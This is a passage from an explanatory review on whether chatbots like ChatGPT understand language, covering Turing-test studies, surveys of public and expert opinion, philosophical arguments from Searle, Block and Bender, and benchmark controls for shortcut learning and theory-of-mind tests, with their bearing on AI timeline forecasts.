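| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These percentages are not comparable with those from 2023 and 2024. In the two-party game, a judge could call every partner human, so GPT-4's 54% should be compared with the 67% for real people. In the three-party game, the judge had to choose between the program and a person. A score of 73% means that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in nearly three out of four games, whereas guessing would give 50%.

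The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's parameters. With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass, but it also means that the score reflects Jones and Bergen's skill in choosing a character as well as the model's skill in playing it. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may not be able to work out what that would take.

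Because five minutes gives people little time to identify a machine, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMA won 56%, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

### What passing the test measures

Judges paid little attention to the abilities Turing had in mind. In the three-party games, they made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They most often justified their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. A gap in a witness's knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for picking that witness as the human. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI.

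Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human and avoids fitting their idea of an AI. This explains how a program can be judged human more often than real people, who have no script and may happen to sound like a chatbot. It also makes passing weak evidence of understanding, because a model that doesn't show its mathematical ability may score higher than one that does.

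The test is harder than this makes it sound. ELIZA's results show that judges don't mistake every program for a human, and to win most of its games, a program has to seem more human than the person it is paired with. Slang and typing errors aren't enough if the replies don't fit the conversation. On an ability-based account, keeping up an invented character for 15 minutes is evidence that a model understands something about people and conversation, though it may not show that the model understands physics.

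Judges can also fail because they overlook clear differences. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected written answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed 3,824 people a human answer and a model's answer and asked them to identify either the human's or the AI's. When asked to find the AI's answer, people scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5, on a scale where 0 means guessing. When asked to find the human's, they scored 1.10 and 0.27.

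People found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4, but its answers were only a little more like human ones. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation identified the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5. When GPT-5 acted as judge, it scored about 2 in both tasks. Much of people's difficulty therefore came from failing to notice or use the clues. The clues that Zhao and colleagues measured were mostly stylistic, and they do not show whether the writer had understood the irony in a story.

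Familiarity with AI did not reliably help judges tell chatbots from people. People who said they knew more about language models did better in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test but not in the later ones. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but no better at identifying the human ones. An expert's impression of a chatbot may be better informed than a newcomer's in other ways, but these results give no reason to assume that the chatbot's style doesn't affect it.

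### Experience and intelligence in the eyes of the public

Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes a survey by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. They asked 300 people in the United States how often they used AI, gave them a short description of ChatGPT, and asked what mental states it could have. Most participants thought it at least possible that such models have conscious experience. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to the models.

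This correlation doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people believe in its inner life, because people who already find it plausible that a machine has feelings may enjoy talking to chatbots more and so use them more often. Following the same people from before their first conversation would help to separate the two explanations.

The finding is also easy to exaggerate, because allowing that an AI might be conscious is much weaker than believing that it is. In University of Waterloo's *Is AI Conscious?*, Colombatto says that for most of the general public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". But in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked for ratings from 1 (ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), and someone who answers 10 has allowed for the possibility but still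 thinks it unlikely. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises the further difficulty that some people who talk about a chatbot's mind are playing along, though it argues that a significant number may really mean it.

Conscious experience is not the same as understanding. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming also had participants rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, which did not include understanding. Ten concerned experience, such as fear, pleasure and guilt, and ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning. The researchers treat the two groups as distinct, so a person can think that ChatGPT reasons well but feels nothing. The intelligence ratings matter far more for forecasting when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

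The cues behind the two kinds of judgement also seem to differ. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make a model seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. A phrase like "I might be wrong" can make a chatbot seem more conscious, whereas in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment expressions of doubt made people trust its answers less. A cue that made a model seem more conscious to some people made it seem less so to others.

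Technical training doesn't prevent such attributions. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and itself. Google rejected the claim.

### Two surveys of specialists

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, language researchers were evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. In all, 480 people completed the survey, and the reported results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

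Among respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. When the statement concerned a model that also had access to data such as images, 67% agreed. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should. Agreement with the text-only statement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe. Americans were heavily overrepresented in the sample, so agreement across the field as a whole may have been below half.

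*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that current systems based on LLMs are intelligent, and 40% thought that future systems built on similar technology would be. Respondents also ticked which beings and machines on a list they considered intelligent, and current LLM chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas.

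The two surveys measured agreement with different statements, so the figures of 51% and 29% don't show that agreement fell as the models got better. The first statement was about whether some model could ever understand language, and the second was about whether existing systems are intelligent. A researcher could consistently agree with the first and reject the second, for instance by thinking that a model can understand language and still be unable to plan. In Højer and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents counted reasoning as relevant to intelligence, but only 57% counted language understanding. The samples also differed, since the later one included neuroscientists, philosophers and others from outside NLP.

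Another number from the later survey appears to show the opposite trend, but this comparison is also shaky. Only 36% of respondents ticked language understanding as something that current LLM systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change from the even split of 2022. Respondents who left a box empty were not necessarily saying that the ability is present, since 47% left embodiment unticked even though ChatGPT has no body. Researchers may well have become readier to credit models with understanding, but showing this would require asking a similar sample the same question.

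### The missing link to timelines

None of the studies reviewed here asked the same people both how much a chatbot understands and when they expect AGI. Two came close but did not ask for a date. Jones and Bergen asked their judges how intelligent they thought AI was. Michael and colleagues asked about both understanding and AGI, and 57% of their respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

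Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an argument by four San Diego academics that current LLMs already amount to AGI by reasonable standards. Anyone who is persuaded by it no longer has to forecast when AGI will arrive. But the four treat adequate conversation as only the lowest of three tiers of evidence. They also rely on the models' success in olympiads and on PhD-level problems, so their argument does not show that fluency alone can change a timeline.

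An experiment could directly test whether a chatbot's apparent understanding shortens people's AI timelines. Researchers could randomly assign people to talk to a warm, expansive version of a model or a terse version with the same facts and mistakes, then ask how well it understood them and when they expect a defined level of AI. If the group with the warmer version gave earlier dates, style would be the cause. For now, the evidence that apparent understanding shortened anyone's timeline comes from people's own explanations, such as Barnett's account of ChatGPT and Hinton's of PaLM.

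## Theoretical arguments: can a system trained on text understand it?

If a program that learned only from text could never understand it, people who shortened their timelines because ChatGPT seemed to understand them had mistaken the appearance of understanding for understanding. Philosophers and linguists have several arguments for that view, some of them decades older than ChatGPT, but none is conclusive. The arguments that matter for timelines are those that imply that such a program will fail at some tasks. The most famous argument, John Searle's Chinese room, is not one of these. Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect, so his argument should not change a forecast even if it is sound.

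### The Chinese room

By the late 1970s some AI researchers claimed that their programs literally understood stories. A program from Roger Schank's group at Yale could process a story about a man who orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, it would answer no, although the story doesn't say.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. The people outside call the batches a story and some questions, and they call what he hands out the answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia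 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the argument:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including ELIZA, so it applies whether programmers wrote the rules or training produced them. In principle, he could run GPT-3 by hand. Producing each word fragment takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so at one multiplication a second, the first fragment would take him about 5,500 years.

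The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". But the philosopher David Cole pointed out that if someone asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer isn't Searle's. Any mind behind the answers would be different from his, so his ignorance is no evidence about what it understands. This is a good objection to Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to think that the second mind exists, and Searle complained that his critics simply insisted that it must.

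Other critics imagined a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that he could do the same with water pipes and valves, and that pipes understand nothing. In a variant that is harder to dismiss, surgeons replace all the neurons of a man called Otto, one at a time, with artificial ones that behave identically. Otto talks exactly as before, so Searle has to say that at some stage Otto stopped meaning anything by his words, though nobody could have noticed.

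The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked the intuition. Waving a magnet in a dark room produces no visible light because the magnet moves far too slowly, but this doesn't refute the theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Similarly, a man who needs 5,500 years per word fragment may be a poor guide to whether the same calculation amounts to understanding at full speed. That is a reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that the fast version understands.

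### Block's machine

Ned Block described a machine whose workings are completely clear, whereas Searle left the contents of his rule book vague. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block noted that English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagined programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

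1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, this machine is intelligent.
2. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints.
3. Therefore intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block put the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, whether or not anyone can build it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. If so, behaviour could still be the right test.

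Block's reply protects his argument but also limits its use against ChatGPT. GPT-3 has about 10¹¹ parameters, far too few to store the table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that language models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text that is not in their training data. The models must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

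The model could still be doing something shallow. Block suggested that a much smaller table, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. He also described a man who looks like a genius at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. A chatbot that reassembles what people have written may owe its brilliance to them in a similar way. But the chess player gets every move from a grandmaster, whereas a model given a new question has no exact answer to copy. Block accepted that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. On his argument, ChatGPT's conversation alone can't settle whether it is intelligent.

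### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to the training data instead of the program. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Linguistic form is what anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate.
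2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Nothing can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies to almost anything. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

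At first this works. A sends B the design of a coconut catapult, and the octopus replies with the sort of praise that B usually gives A's inventions. A assumes the message comes from someone who knows what a coconut is, so she supplies the meaning herself. The octopus could not build the catapult, or even pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Then a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has never seen a similar message, so it has no useful reply.

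The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, however well it converses, and the second is that its ignorance will eventually show in its behaviour. The second has held up poorly for ordinary emergencies, since ChatGPT gives reasonable advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the web is full of advice from people who have met bears, while the octopus had only two islanders to listen to. But that would mean the octopus fails because its text describes too little of the world, not because text consists only of form.

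In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about the costs and harms of very large models. The paper describes a language model as a stochastic parrot, a system that strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. On this account, the text seems coherent because readers can't help imagining a writer who meant something by it. This explains how people could be fooled, and it fits the experiments in which longer explanations raised trust without helping readers spot mistakes. But it assumes that the model has no access to meaning, so it isn't separate evidence for that claim.

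### What text contains

The third premise is the weak point in Bender and Koller's argument. People write in response to the world, so text is evidence about the world as well as a sequence of marks. Suppose a text says that Ashby is 3 miles from Borley, Borley is 4 miles from Corley, and Corley is 5 miles from Ashby. The text doesn't mention a right angle at Borley, but the distances imply one. With hundreds of towns, the distances determine the whole map, except for which way is north and whether the map is a mirror image.

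More text could settle those points too, such as a sentence saying that the sun sets over Corley. But each new sentence relates words to other words, so a system could learn every relation in the landscape and still be unable to point to Ashby. Bender and Koller are right if meaning is only the link between the word and the town. If it also includes how things are related, text can teach a good deal of it.

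Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, because people know how it relates to energy, friction and fraud. Text is rich evidence of such relations, so a model can learn them without seeing anything. They conclude that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but they don't claim that models have full human understanding.

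Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with this theory of meaning. If a concept's meaning depends on its place in the whole network, any change to the network could change every meaning in it. It is also unclear how relations between words could determine whether a sentence is true. And learned correlations between words may only imitate the inferences that give a concept its role. Block, who helped to develop the theory, required the network to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any ordinary sense. The theory works better for abstract concepts such as "justice" than for sensory ones such as "red".

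Other philosophers answer the pointing problem directly. A person who never met Aristotle and knows almost nothing about him can still refer to him, because speakers have passed the name along since someone first used it for him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way if the model belongs to the community that uses them. Critics object that a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model understands its words, since the sentences in an encyclopaedia also refer to Aristotle without the encyclopaedia understanding them.

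Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that next-word prediction alone may not give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, but that fine-tuning on human preferences (RLHF) can, because it selects states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If they are right, the training that made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to may also have made its words refer to things in the world. But labellers reward answers that seem accurate to them, so this training selects for truth only as far as they can recognise it.

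### Does good prediction require understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton's argument starts from the training that the sceptics regard as the problem. In outline:

1. A model can predict the next word accurately, across all kinds of text, only if it understands the text.
2. Large language models predict accurately across very many kinds of text.
3. Therefore they understand at least much of it.

A language model might have to predict the next word of this invented passage: "Anna put the cake in the fridge and went out. Ben moved it to the cupboard. When Anna came home, she looked for the cake in the". The best next word is "fridge", but a model that favoured the most recently mentioned place would choose "cupboard". To do well on many passages like this, a model would need something that tracks what a character believes separately from where the object is.

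The disputed step is the inference that training produces understanding because understanding would help a model predict text. Training changes the parameters in whatever way lowers the error on the training text. If a simple heuristic predicts most passages correctly, or if passages that require understanding are rare, a model may never acquire the ability to handle them all.

Grammar is a case where the step seems to hold. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this wrong, though it would be right about many simpler sentences. Millière and Buckner report an experiment with models whose training text always had the subject right next to the verb. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have fitted that text perfectly, yet the models still chose the correct verb when many words separated it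 from its subject. Training had produced a more general rule than the data required.

Arithmetic is a case where it failed, at least for a time. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Against LLM Reductionism* noted that language models could not reliably multiply four-digit numbers, despite all the program code in their training data, and concluded that prediction gives a model "zero incentive" to learn the method. Zero is too strong. The usual penalty for a token is

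−ln P(the token that actually came next)

so guessing a digit with a probability of 1 in 10 costs 2.3, while a built-in calculator would bring the cost close to 0. But suppose that only one token in a million is such a digit. Learning to multiply would then lower the average penalty by 0.0000023. An improvement of just 0.001 on the word "the", which makes up about a twentieth of English text, would be worth about 20 times as much. The incentive exists, but it is tiny.

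Hinton's first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, because a model can predict most text well and still lack an ability that would improve its predictions. It is also a mistake to infer from a model's training on word prediction that it can do nothing else, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The training objective describes how the network was produced, not what it does once trained. Finding out whether a particular model understands a particular subject requires experiments on that model.

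### Bodies and concepts

Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun (2022) argued that language is too narrow a source of knowledge, because people learn much of what they know by seeing, moving and handling things, and never put most of it into words. They concluded that a system trained on language alone would not come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) quotes this and gives the example of a tickle. A model can use the word correctly, but people understand it by connecting it to a sensation.

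Browning and LeCun credit language models with a "shallow understanding", so they disagree with Bender and Koller as well as with Hinton. They think learning from video and movement could supply what text leaves out. Searle considered a robot with a camera and said that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. Browning and LeCun would judge a text-only ChatGPT much as Searle would, but they would judge a robot that has learned its way around a kitchen very differently.

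It is hard to know how much sensory experience a task needs. A tickle is a favourable example for the argument because the sensation is most of the meaning. Text can convey much more about tax law, or even about how a hamburger differs from a sandwich. The strict claim about language alone does not cover models that also learn from images, though these models may still lack whatever people gain by acting on things and seeing what happens.

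Mitchell and Krakauer divide the debate into three questions. Is it a category error to say that language models understand, because they only associate words with words? Do the models form something like human concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect? If they don't, could an enormous number of statistical correlations serve the same function?

Searle would answer yes to the first question, as would Bender and Koller for different reasons, and anyone convinced by them doesn't need to ask the other two. Hinton's argument supports a yes to the second. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer thought that models still lacked, apart from "limited sparks", the robust generalisation that human concepts make possible. They compare human understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's many circles to Newton's single law of gravity, which needs far less data and explains what causes the motion.

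Their third question is awkward for both sides. If correlations let a system handle new cases as well as causal concepts do, calling them "spurious" starts to seem like an objection to the system's method rather than its results. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that relying on such correlations might be a new, non-human form of understanding. That fits easily with an ability-based account, but a model-based account would first require knowing what the correlations amount to inside the network.

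### The exchange in Nature, 2026

By 2026 the argument from behaviour had much more behaviour to draw on. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the four San Diego academics who hold that AGI has arrived, argue by comparison with people:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because they perform well across many subjects.
2. Current language models perform at least as broadly and as well.
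3. No difference between people and models justifies a stricter standard for models.
4. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

They focus mostly on the third premise. According to Johnson, they point out that no person is perfect or can do every cognitive task, and that people also misremember things. They answer the demand for a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example shows that someone can be intelligent without being able to move much, but not that someone could become intelligent without ever having had a body. Hawking had walked and handled things before his illness, and he could still see and hear.

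In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from human beings. Engineers built language models, and in Vannacci's view the models' known mechanism, the statistical optimisation of word prediction, is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, Vannacci would want cognitive behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

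Vannacci is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence when it has another explanation. People who read ELIZA's rules stop crediting it with insight. But those rules explain each of ELIZA's replies. Saying that a model "optimises word prediction" doesn't explain why it solved one problem and failed at another. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's test may also be impossible to pass. Everything a computer does follows from its mechanism, so even a machine that could do anything a person can would fail the test.

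The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four conflate general intelligence with "AGI". The distinction matters for timelines because a person can have general intelligence and be unable to do most jobs. A model could therefore match that person and still be far from HLMI, which covers every task.

### Which arguments bear on timelines

A system might lack understanding in Searle's sense and still do all human work. Let S be the claim that Searle is right. A forecaster's probability of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2050 is

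P(FAOL) = P(S) × P(FAOL | S) + P(not S) × P(FAOL | not S)

FAOL depends only on what machines can do and at what cost, and the Chinese room argument sets no limit on either. The probability of FAOL should therefore be the same if Searle is right as if he is wrong. If it is 30% in both cases, the forecast is 30% however confident the forecaster is in Searle's argument. Block's argument shouldn't change the forecast either, since he thought an unintelligent robot could in principle have every behavioural capacity that people have.

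Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of labor by 2050 a probability of 10% if systems without physical experience face a serious barrier, and 40% if they don't. A forecaster who thinks the barrier is as likely as not should then say 25%, and one who is 80% sure of it should say 16%. The stochastic parrot view can affect the forecast in the same way if it implies that models will fail on truly new problems, because much valuable work consists of such problems.

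Hinton's argument supports earlier dates. If better prediction brings more understanding, companies can improve understanding by training larger models on more text, without a new idea. But the argument doesn't establish how quickly understanding would improve, and the multiplication example suggests that some abilities could arrive late because they hardly affect the average prediction error.

The effect of a barrier also depends on the milestone. Lack of physical experience is an obvious obstacle to HLMI and FAOL, which include folding laundry and repairing pipes. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a form of AGI that excludes physical work. Lack of physical experience matters less for that milestone, unless people also need such experience to reason well in desk work.

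## Tests of what the models can do

Tests can settle whether a particular model will fail on new problems, which arguments about text and meaning can't. On the tests most relevant to understanding, GPT-3.5 did worse than its conversation suggested. It solved 20% of a strict set of stories about other people's beliefs, and small changes to a story could reverse its answers. GPT-4 did much better on the same stories a few months later, and by 2025 the best models passed most of the altered versions. Shortcut learning, in which a model gets right answers from incidental patterns in the data rather than from the ability being tested, makes all these results harder to interpret.

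### An argument test that needed no arguments

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model must pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do, and the first is correct. BERT's best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%.

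Niven and Kao doubted the result, because an item like this seems to require knowing what a search engine is and what choice has to do with monopoly. They hid the claim and the reason and showed BERT only the two assumptions. Nobody can solve the problem in that form, but BERT still reached 71%. It was using cue words, and two quantities describe how useful such a word is:

coverage = share of all items in which the word appears in only one of the two options

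productivity = share of those items in which the option with the word is correct

For "not", the coverage was 64% and the productivity 61%. Someone who chose the option with "not" when only one option contained it, and tossed a coin otherwise, would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, without reading anything else. BERT could combine "not" with many weaker cues, such as "is", "do" and "cannot".

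To remove the cues, Niven and Kao gave every item a twin with the opposite claim. In the Google example, the twin claims that Google is a harmful monopoly, which makes the other assumption the correct one. Any word that points to the right answer in one item therefore points to the wrong answer in its twin. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

The twins are matched controls because they change the right answer while leaving the wording almost the same. Testers can also write new items, which stops a model from relying on memorised answers but not on a cue that the new items share with the old. They can alter a familiar item so that its answer should change, then see whether the model repeats the familiar answer. And they can check whether the test was in the training data by searching the data or by comparing scores on items published before and after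 the data's cutoff date.

The last check matters more for GPT-3.5 than it did for BERT. BERT was trained on 1,210 items from the same collection as the test, so it could learn that collection's quirks. Testers usually don't train GPT-3.5 on such items, but its training data includes a large part of the web, where the test itself may appear. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that for models of this size, any test may contain correlations too complex for people to notice. No finite test can rule that out, but each control leaves fewer shortcuts that could explain a good score.

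### Two causal puzzles

A reader of *Updating my AI timelines* found ChatGPT better than text-davinci-002 at causal puzzles and gave two examples. In one, Pete and Steve both throw a rock at the same window, and it shatters. The question is whether the window would have shattered if Pete had not thrown his rock. Steve's rock would have been enough to break it, so a rule that removing a cause removes its effect gives the wrong answer. The reader reported that text-davinci-002 gave nonsense answers to this kind of question half the time.

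In the other puzzle, an unfit policeman running slowly after a fast thief slips on oil that Ann has spilled, and the thief gets away. The thief would almost certainly have got away without the oil too, but text-davinci-002 answered that the policeman would have caught him.

Another reader later tried both puzzles on several models. text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo all got the rocks puzzle right and the policeman puzzle wrong. A model from Cohere got both right, and Anthropic's Claude 1.2 got both wrong. Adding an instruction to think, which often helps, made text-davinci-002 fail on the rocks puzzle and Claude 1.2 succeed.

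The puzzles are well designed because applying a simple rule gives a different answer from understanding the situation. But the retest used only two tries per model, and a model that is right half the time will get both right a quarter of the time. The retest found no difference between text-davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and nobody published a count for the original ChatGPT. The first reader's impression of an improvement may have been correct, but these results don't establish it.

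### Standard examinations

Examinations have many more questions and a human scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for both models, including these:

| Examination | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 (about 10th percentile) | 298 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for law school entry (120 to 180) | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
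| SAT, reading and writing (out of 800) | 670 (about 87th) | 710 (about 93rd) |
| SAT, mathematics (out of 800) | 590 (about 70th) | 700 (about 89th) |
| AP Calculus BC, for advanced school pupils (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 read much better than it calculated. People who judged it by its prose were seeing it at its best.

GPT-4's famous bar exam percentile is misleading. Eric Martínez showed in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that it came from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He put the same answers at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed.

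Overlap with the training data is a more serious problem. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a check by the programmer Horace He. GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised solutions. This doesn't show that the exam scores are inflated in the same way, but it is a reason to prefer tests whose questions the model can't have seen.

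### Kosinski's false-belief stories

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about a character who believes something false, because a child who reports the facts instead of the character's belief will answer wrongly. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave 40 such stories to a series of models. In the March version of his preprint, text-davinci-003 solved 90%, about as many as seven-year-olds do, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

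An assistant who did not know the hypothesis had written the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data ended before September 2021, so the models could not have memorised these stories. They could still have answered correctly by using a shortcut. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. A model would get this right if it always assumed that the character was wrong or always repeated the label.

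Kosinski posted seven versions of the paper between February 2023 and November 2024, and reviewers persuaded him to add controls. The later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), pairs each story with three others in which the character's belief is true. In these, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the bag's contents and she believes him. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". The model has to say both what is in the bag and what Sam believes, so it must get 16 answers right to solve one task.

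| Model | Preprint, March 2023 | After rewording | With true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 70% | | 5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | | 75% |

gpt-3.5-turbo also solved 20%, which is below the average for three-year-olds. The journal *PNAS* printed these lower figures in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024).

The new scoring is harsh. If a model gets each of a task's 16 answers right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it solves the task with probability p¹⁶. A score of 20% then requires a p of only about 90%, and 75% requires about 98%. Kosinski notes that studies of people usually score less strictly, so the comparison with children is unfair to the models. But text-davinci-003's mistakes were not independent. Adding the true-belief stories lowered its score from 60% to 20%, as one would expect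 if it often predicted a false belief whether or not the character held one. GPT-4's score fell much less.

The early scores were still being cited in 2026, after they had been corrected. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 93% and performed at the level of a nine-year-old. Wright's Fortune article, *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026), gives scores of 40% for GPT-3 and 95% for GPT-4 but doesn't mention the stricter scores.

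### Ullman's alterations

Within weeks of the first preprint, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on eight slightly altered versions of two of Kosinski's stories. When the popcorn bag was transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

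In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket. But it also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat, would think it was in the basket. Ullman suggests that the training data contains many versions of this story, and that the model may have picked up from them the pattern of people looking for a thing where it isn't.

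In the transparent-bag test, a differently worded question about what Sam loves eating produced the right answer, popcorn, with a probability of 58%. Ullman had first reported a failure on this question too, and traced the difference to an accidental double space.

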